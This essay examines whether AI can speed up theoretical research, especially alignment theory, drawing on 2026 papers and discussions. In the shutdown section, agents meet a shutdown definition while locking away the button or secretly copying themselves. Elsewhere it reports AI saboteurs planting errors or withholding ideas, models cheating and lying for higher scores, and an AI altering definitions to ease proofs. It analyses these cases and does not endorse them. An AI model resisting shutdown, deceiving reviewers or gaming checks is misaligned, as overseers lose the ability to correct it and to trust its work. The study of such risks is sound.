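Forethought's researchers worried most that waiting for experiments would limit the speed of research, but pure theory needs no experiments. Their scenario assumes that each AI copy of a researcher can do anything that a person with a computer can do, 30 times as fast. That assumption implies thirty years of theory in one year, even if only one copy of each researcher did any work. The scenario also assumes enough computing power to run all the copies. Theory needs computing power too, although OpenAI's October solutions each needed very little compared with training a large model.

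The same reasoning excludes Amodei's forecast for biology, which rests largely on how long experiments take. Some theoretical fields also rely partly on experiments. A theory of how neural networks learn starts from reasoning, but researchers will want to test its predictions on real networks, and those tests also need computing power.

Other limits don't involve experiments. One of the researchers feared that extra AI workers might create work for one another, such as code review, and that could happen to AI theorists too. In the trials, the agents mainly showed poor judgment. They dropped ideas too early and didn't know when a question was properly answered, and a theorist has to make both decisions without experiments.

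We can't tell from the interviews whether AI will compress decades of theory into a year, because their premise was that AI copies are as good as the people they replace. Kirgis and colleagues found that on open-ended questions AI wasn't yet that good.

### Why AI looks better in mathematics

Chance partly explains how AI could fail to write an acceptable conference paper in the same year as it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch's invention test and the two unpublished papers cover only three research questions in total. At OpenAI's October success rate of about 9 percent, the model would have had about a three in four chance of failing on all of three randomly chosen problems. The people running those trials also had to report what happened, whereas the 91 percent of OpenAI's problems that the model failed to solve get little attention.

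Feedback also differs greatly between mathematics and machine learning. When a proof in Lean fails, the checker identifies the line that doesn't follow. The agents' AI reviewer repeatedly told them that their papers weren't good enough, and they didn't know what to do about it. Machine learning scores are also noisy, so a useless method can look better after enough reruns, while a false proof fails however often it is checked. A checker would also have stopped the agent that concluded from six failed approaches that no approach could work, because in mathematics that claim needs its own proof. Attempts that are only arguments also take few resources, so Claude could try hundreds of ideas that failed on the way to its August result.

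The mathematical problems came with a clear goal, and nobody had to judge whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be interesting. The agents in the trials had to decide what would count as a good answer, and they usually settled for a modest one. AI does much better on AI research when the goal is a number, such as training time, because an agent can see at once whether it has improved. Faster, Please's *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* mentions an agent that cut the training time of a small language model by 18 percent without help from its owner, Andrej Karpathy.

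The trials also used older or weaker models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, was already behind the best public models when Kirgis and colleagues published, while many of the mathematical results came from models that the companies hadn't released. Kirgis's team plans to repeat the test with stronger models, which will probably help, since higher reasoning effort had already improved the agents' literature reviews and writing. But Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were among the strongest public models in November, and both models still relied on their first attempts.

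Alpöge supplied some of the missing judgment in the best-known mathematical case by steering the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The agents in the trials had nobody to steer them. But OpenAI's model solved hundreds of problems in October with hardly any steering, so a clear goal and a reliable check can sometimes make up for a lack of good human judgment.

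## Theory that no computer can check: alignment theory and philosophy

Theorists in alignment and philosophy often have neither a clear goal nor a reliable way to check their work. Alignment researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but nobody has a good mathematical definition of "safe". *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician's 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, admits this and argues that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

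A proof checker doesn't supply definitions. The 2026 Adam Mickiewicz University lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out that it also can't guarantee that a statement means what the mathematician intended. When the definitions are new, such a mismatch can be the main risk.

### A proof that an agent accepts shutdown

Suppose people want an AI agent that they can turn off with a button. Someone proposes that an agent accepts shutdown if it stops in every situation where somebody has pressed the button. If π(h) is what the agent does after a history h, the definition is:

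for every h, if someone has pressed the button in h, then π(h) = stop

An agent that provably meets this definition is easy to build. If its program begins with an instruction to stop whenever someone has pressed the button, the proof takes a line or two, and Lean verifies it.

An agent whose program begins with the same instruction could spend its first day locking the room that contains the button. It would still stop if anyone pressed the button, so it accepts shutdown by the definition. So does an agent that secretly starts a copy of itself, without the instruction, on another computer. Lean correctly accepts the proof for both agents, but the theorem doesn't show whether anyone can turn them off.

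One possible repair is to require that the agent never make a press less likely than if it had done nothing. That excludes the agent that locks the door, but it still allows the agent with the secret copy, and it also excludes a good assistant. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the owners would press the button if the assistant did nothing, and a 1 percent chance after a week of excellent work. An agent that lied about its work could cause the same drop, so to distinguish the two, the definition would have to mention deception, which would then need to be defined too.

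An AI could help people find these flaws by searching for harmful agents that meet a definition, and Lean could confirm that they meet it. The Manifund proposal includes "sanity check lemmas", small theorems that ought to hold if a definition is right. Here, one lemma would state that the door-locking agent doesn't meet the definition, and another that the good assistant does. The first lemma is false for the original definition, and the second is false for the repaired one.

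But a person or an AI had to think of the locked door. One harmful agent that fits a definition of "safe" is enough to refute it, but no list of examples can prove the definition right. Someone also has to judge which agents are harmful, and "harmful" is no better defined than "safe". Leaving the definitions to an AI is risky too, since the proposal's author has seen Claude Code occasionally change one to make a theorem easier to prove.

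### Correct proofs on both sides

In decision theory, both sides of a dispute can have correct proofs. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

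If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains. Evidential decision theory defines a rational choice by the first calculation, and causal decision theory by the second. Lean could check both calculations in an instant, but that wouldn't settle which definition is right, which philosophers have argued about for more than 50 years.

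An AI might well produce a new argument that helps, but people would then need some way to tell that it was good.

### How people could judge the work

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as one of the main obstacles. He wants people to build an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such an AI should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and would then help solve the rest of the alignment problem. But even if an AI is able to do this research, people may not be able to get it to do so. If reviewers can't evaluate its work, the AI may learn to appeal to their biases or to cheat, or they may not know what to make of its output.

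Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating the output from evaluating the process that produced it. To check a string theory textbook, you can try to follow the claims, or you can look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real evaluation involves some of both.

AI can help people evaluate output by dividing a hard question into easier ones, or by having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Carlsmith doesn't know how much these methods can help. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split up and AIs debated it.

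Researchers can evaluate the process by studying an AI's behaviour and internal workings to predict how it will act where nobody can check its output. For example, they could train it on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If people can't check its answers at difficulty 3, the test result is at least some evidence of how well it does there.

How well all this works depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith's three kinds are:

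| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | By whether a score improves | Reducing a model's errors in predicting text |
| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and mathematical checking | Physics, biology, mathematics, experiments on AI models |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Philosophy, futurism, some alignment theory |

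The kinds of research differ in how people can judge the work, not in how much imagination it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. People judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing, and never get to see the answer. Carlsmith considers people's record in such research fairly weak, because so many disagreements persist. His examples include theories of agency, critiques of alignment methods that nobody can test yet, and overall arguments that a system is safe.

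AI agents are already doing well at alignment research when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failings, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks measure. They also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven failings for which people proposed something, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and took 6.4 hours on average to find. The comparison isn't fair, because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. But it does show that AI can make progress on these failings when a benchmark measures success.

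### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when no benchmark can check the work, mistakes could survive even if the AI has no wish to deceive. They focus mostly on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgment is systematically flawed. If people train an AI on their own approval, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they miss. Some may also be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model under test that it is being watched.

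Combining correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose five pieces of evidence suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is 1 in 100,000. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be close to 1 in 10. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so their results may be much less independent than they look.

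Most sciences eventually correct such errors, as physics did with the ether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because people might learn of a mistake only after they have released a dangerous system. An error in a purely philosophical theory usually does less harm, but experiments may never reveal it.

Getting good theory from an AI is harder if the AI wants to deceive its reviewers. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who is trying to make the company fail, as opposed to one who makes honest mistakes or just wants a good review. Reviewers need stricter standards for a saboteur's work, because it plans its errors to escape their notice. It might also hold back good ideas, and reviewers can't detect that by checking the work it hands in.

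Carlsmith thought in 2025 that current models were quite unlikely to be scheming in this way. More than a year later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that today's training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He said none of the proposed fixes was dependable yet (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Wanting a high score isn't the same as plotting to take power, but either can ruin research that people can't check.

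### Carlsmith's reasons for hope

Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. Companies want AI to design products and cure diseases, which also requires judging work that has no simple score, so they will put a lot of effort into learning how to judge it. People also only need to recognise work as good as a top researcher's, which is a lower standard than recognising the truth about agency or ethics. Philosophers agree much more about whether an argument is interesting, or an objection forceful, than about who is right.

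His main hope is to automate experimental alignment research first, then use a lot of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them can catch them with AI help. They could also ask an AI whose training data ends at a certain date to forecast what happened next. Thousands of AI researchers could run such experiments at computer speed.

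Bowkis and colleagues accept that better oversight is one of two leading options. The other is to train AI on tasks people can check and rely on it to generalise. But they argue that methods such as debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. Experiments with planted mistakes don't obviously help, because the experimenters know where they put the mistakes, while the worrying mistakes are the ones everybody makes.

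Carlsmith suggests that people could watch the work as the AI produces it and step in only when they see a problem. If they notice problems in time, this plan would not slow the research much, so it would allow a high compression factor.

### Confining people to the assumptions

Another approach is to have people judge only the assumptions and let a machine check everything that follows. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) built such a system in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. An AI agent proposes a model of a scientific problem and derives an answer in Lean. A person then reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and approves them or sends them back.

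A test of this approach used two agents and four small problems, such as estimating the number of fish in a lake and predicting how fast coffee cools. Both agents solved all four. The person had to read between 16 and 97 lines per proof, or 292 of 2,277 lines in total (13 percent). Cutting reading time by a factor of 30 would require a share of about 3 percent if every line took equally long to read, and assumptions probably take longer than the average line. One agent's work on the fish problem also needed six rounds of human review.

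The share that people have to judge should fall as proofs get longer. In the Riemann proof, the statement was a tiny part of 17 million lines. The method therefore works best where short statements have long proofs. The Manifund proposal has the same limitation, since people write every definition and theorem and AI supplies most of the proofs. The shutdown proof is one or two lines long, so people have to judge nearly everything in it.

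Philosophy often has short proofs and disputed premises too. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Each theorem shows that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy every condition on a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. People who accept the proofs still disagree about which condition to give up. An AI that found a hundred such theorems overnight would help philosophers by showing which views can't be combined, but they would still have to choose among the rest.

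Some alignment theory is ordinary mathematics, though, and the 2026 results in mathematics do apply to it. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus set up in 2026, had AI agents translate a famous theorem in geometry into Lean. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens and produced some 600,000 lines. Resolution has already used them to extend parts of its theory of how neural networks learn. Before the translation began, a researcher worked out a 112-page plan with the agents that closely followed the existing literature, so nobody had to invent the central definitions.

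Resolution's founders, who include two of Bowkis's co-authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also argue that theory makes automation safer, because an idea then has to hold up both in a mathematical argument and in an experiment. Their theories simplify reality a great deal, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt, which an experiment could reduce. The founders are not confident that automated research will work in time.

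### Will AI take up an unfinished theory?

Nesov argues that long-horizon theory is worth working on now because AI could finish it. In the replies to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic objected that someone must first decide to use AI for this. If AI companies' leaders don't respect a line of research, Jurkovic argued, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, and the human work will have been almost useless. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of why their work matters.

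John Wentworth replied that company leaders hardly matter. No company is far ahead of the others, and as long as one of them sells access to a nearly leading model, outsiders can use it to work on whatever they like. Theorists should therefore learn to use AI researchers well.

Others doubted that access would last. Companies might use most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that are too dangerous to sell or more profitable to keep to themselves. A short lag could also matter more than it does today. If AI made research 30 times faster, an outsider with models 90 days old would be more than seven years behind at the human pace of research.

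Events in 2026 support both sides. Many of the year's mathematical results came from models that outsiders couldn't use, and Resolution's founders expect that outsiders may need strong security to get access to the best models. But outsiders can pay for a lot of theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million. That equals the token cost of 800 projects like the one in geometry, though the grant also has to cover salaries. For theorists, getting access to the best models looks like a bigger problem than paying to run them.

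The human theory might also be wrong. Charbel-Raphaël argued that a flawed agenda could do harm by entrenching bad ideas, and that people might do better to pass on less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods or verification. This objection is stronger because AI agents in the trials tended to stick with their first approach. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the human ideas brought no improvement. But those agents had benchmarks to aim at, whereas Nesov had in mind theories for which people can offer only a partly worked-out idea of what to look for.

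Several readers pointed out that the whole plan depends on being able to trust the AI. With Lean, people wouldn't have to trust the AI's proofs, but they would still have to judge its definitions themselves or find other evidence that it had chosen them in good faith.

### What theorists say about using AI

The most detailed account of AI in agent foundations comes from the answers to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a LessWrong question from March 2026. A theorist who works with David Lorell wrote that they try to hand something to a language model about once a day. The model worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to their problem, and it occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, it was almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense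 together.

The same discussion continued after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out. AI had made the pair's coding dramatically faster, but its taste was mediocre. The new models were better at what the old ones already did fairly well, but it was still unclear whether they were better at new theory. If looking things up and coding took a third of such a theorist's time, doing both instantly would make the work only 1.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

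Other reports are more favourable. According to thezvi's *AI #176 Part 1*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field, thought Fable was a large step up in decision theory. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October post about people who fail to cooperate with their future selves, uses mathematics developed with substantial help from AI (LessWrong.ru, *Сборщик RSS-лент*). In November, Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* retold a New York Times story about the Alignment Research Center, a group of eight looking for mathematical ways to predict what an AI will do. Reese Pathak, a visiting statistician, said that AI now solves in hours problems that Pathak had expected to spend years on.

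These accounts are consistent if AI is good at theory once somebody has stated the problem. In the theory of machine learning, where most problems come with precise definitions, Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, found that AI could write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Finding a new framework for agency is different because it involves working out how to state the problem. But the discouraging report comes from one pair of researchers and predates the Riemann proof, and nobody has run a controlled test of the newest models on this kind of work.

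### Work that would help now

If so, stating problems precisely is probably the most useful thing people can do in advance. They would be doing some of the work that AI does worst, and once they have turned a vague question into a mathematical one, AI can attack it as it attacked the problems of 2026. Some of the questions are very basic. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether agency is a good way to think about alignment and, if it is, what "agency" means. Resolution's founders suggest that even in mathematics, choosing good definitions may be the hardest part.

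Jurkovic advised postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy, and the same advice now seems to apply to long, routine proofs.

Definitions are more useful if they come with tests. A public library could store each definition with examples that should pass and examples that should fail, like the good assistant and the agent that locks the door. This would speed up later verification, since people could reuse definitions that had already survived many attempts to break them. The Manifund proposal also suggests testing how well people spot deliberately misleading definitions, which would show how far anyone should rely on human approval.

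Someone must be able to judge the work, and people learn to do that slowly. The Resolution founders say it takes long experience and intensive mentoring, and AI may not shorten this much. If AI theorists did thirty years of theory in one year, a student who started a five-year doctorate when they arrived would finish four years after that theory was done.

Some of this training has begun. Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, and it is hiring dozens of theorists for a first research term in January (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*). Roth's graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers auditing the assumptions behind a guarantee. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. However, Resolution doesn't plan to hire people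 who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders concede that this could leave such people with fewer opportunities.

Starting the longest chains early helps with serial dependence. Suppose a theory needs ten results, each depending on the one before, and each takes an AI 41 days, the total time for the dated steps towards the Riemann proof. The chain takes 410 days and misses a one-year deadline by about six weeks. If people complete the first two steps beforehand, the rest take 328 days and meet the deadline.

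Nobody knows which chain is the longest, or whether its first steps go in the right direction. Finding early uses for those steps would help, because people could then test them before an AI builds on them. Resolution's founders expect that some of the deep ideas in agent foundations can already improve methods for today's language models.
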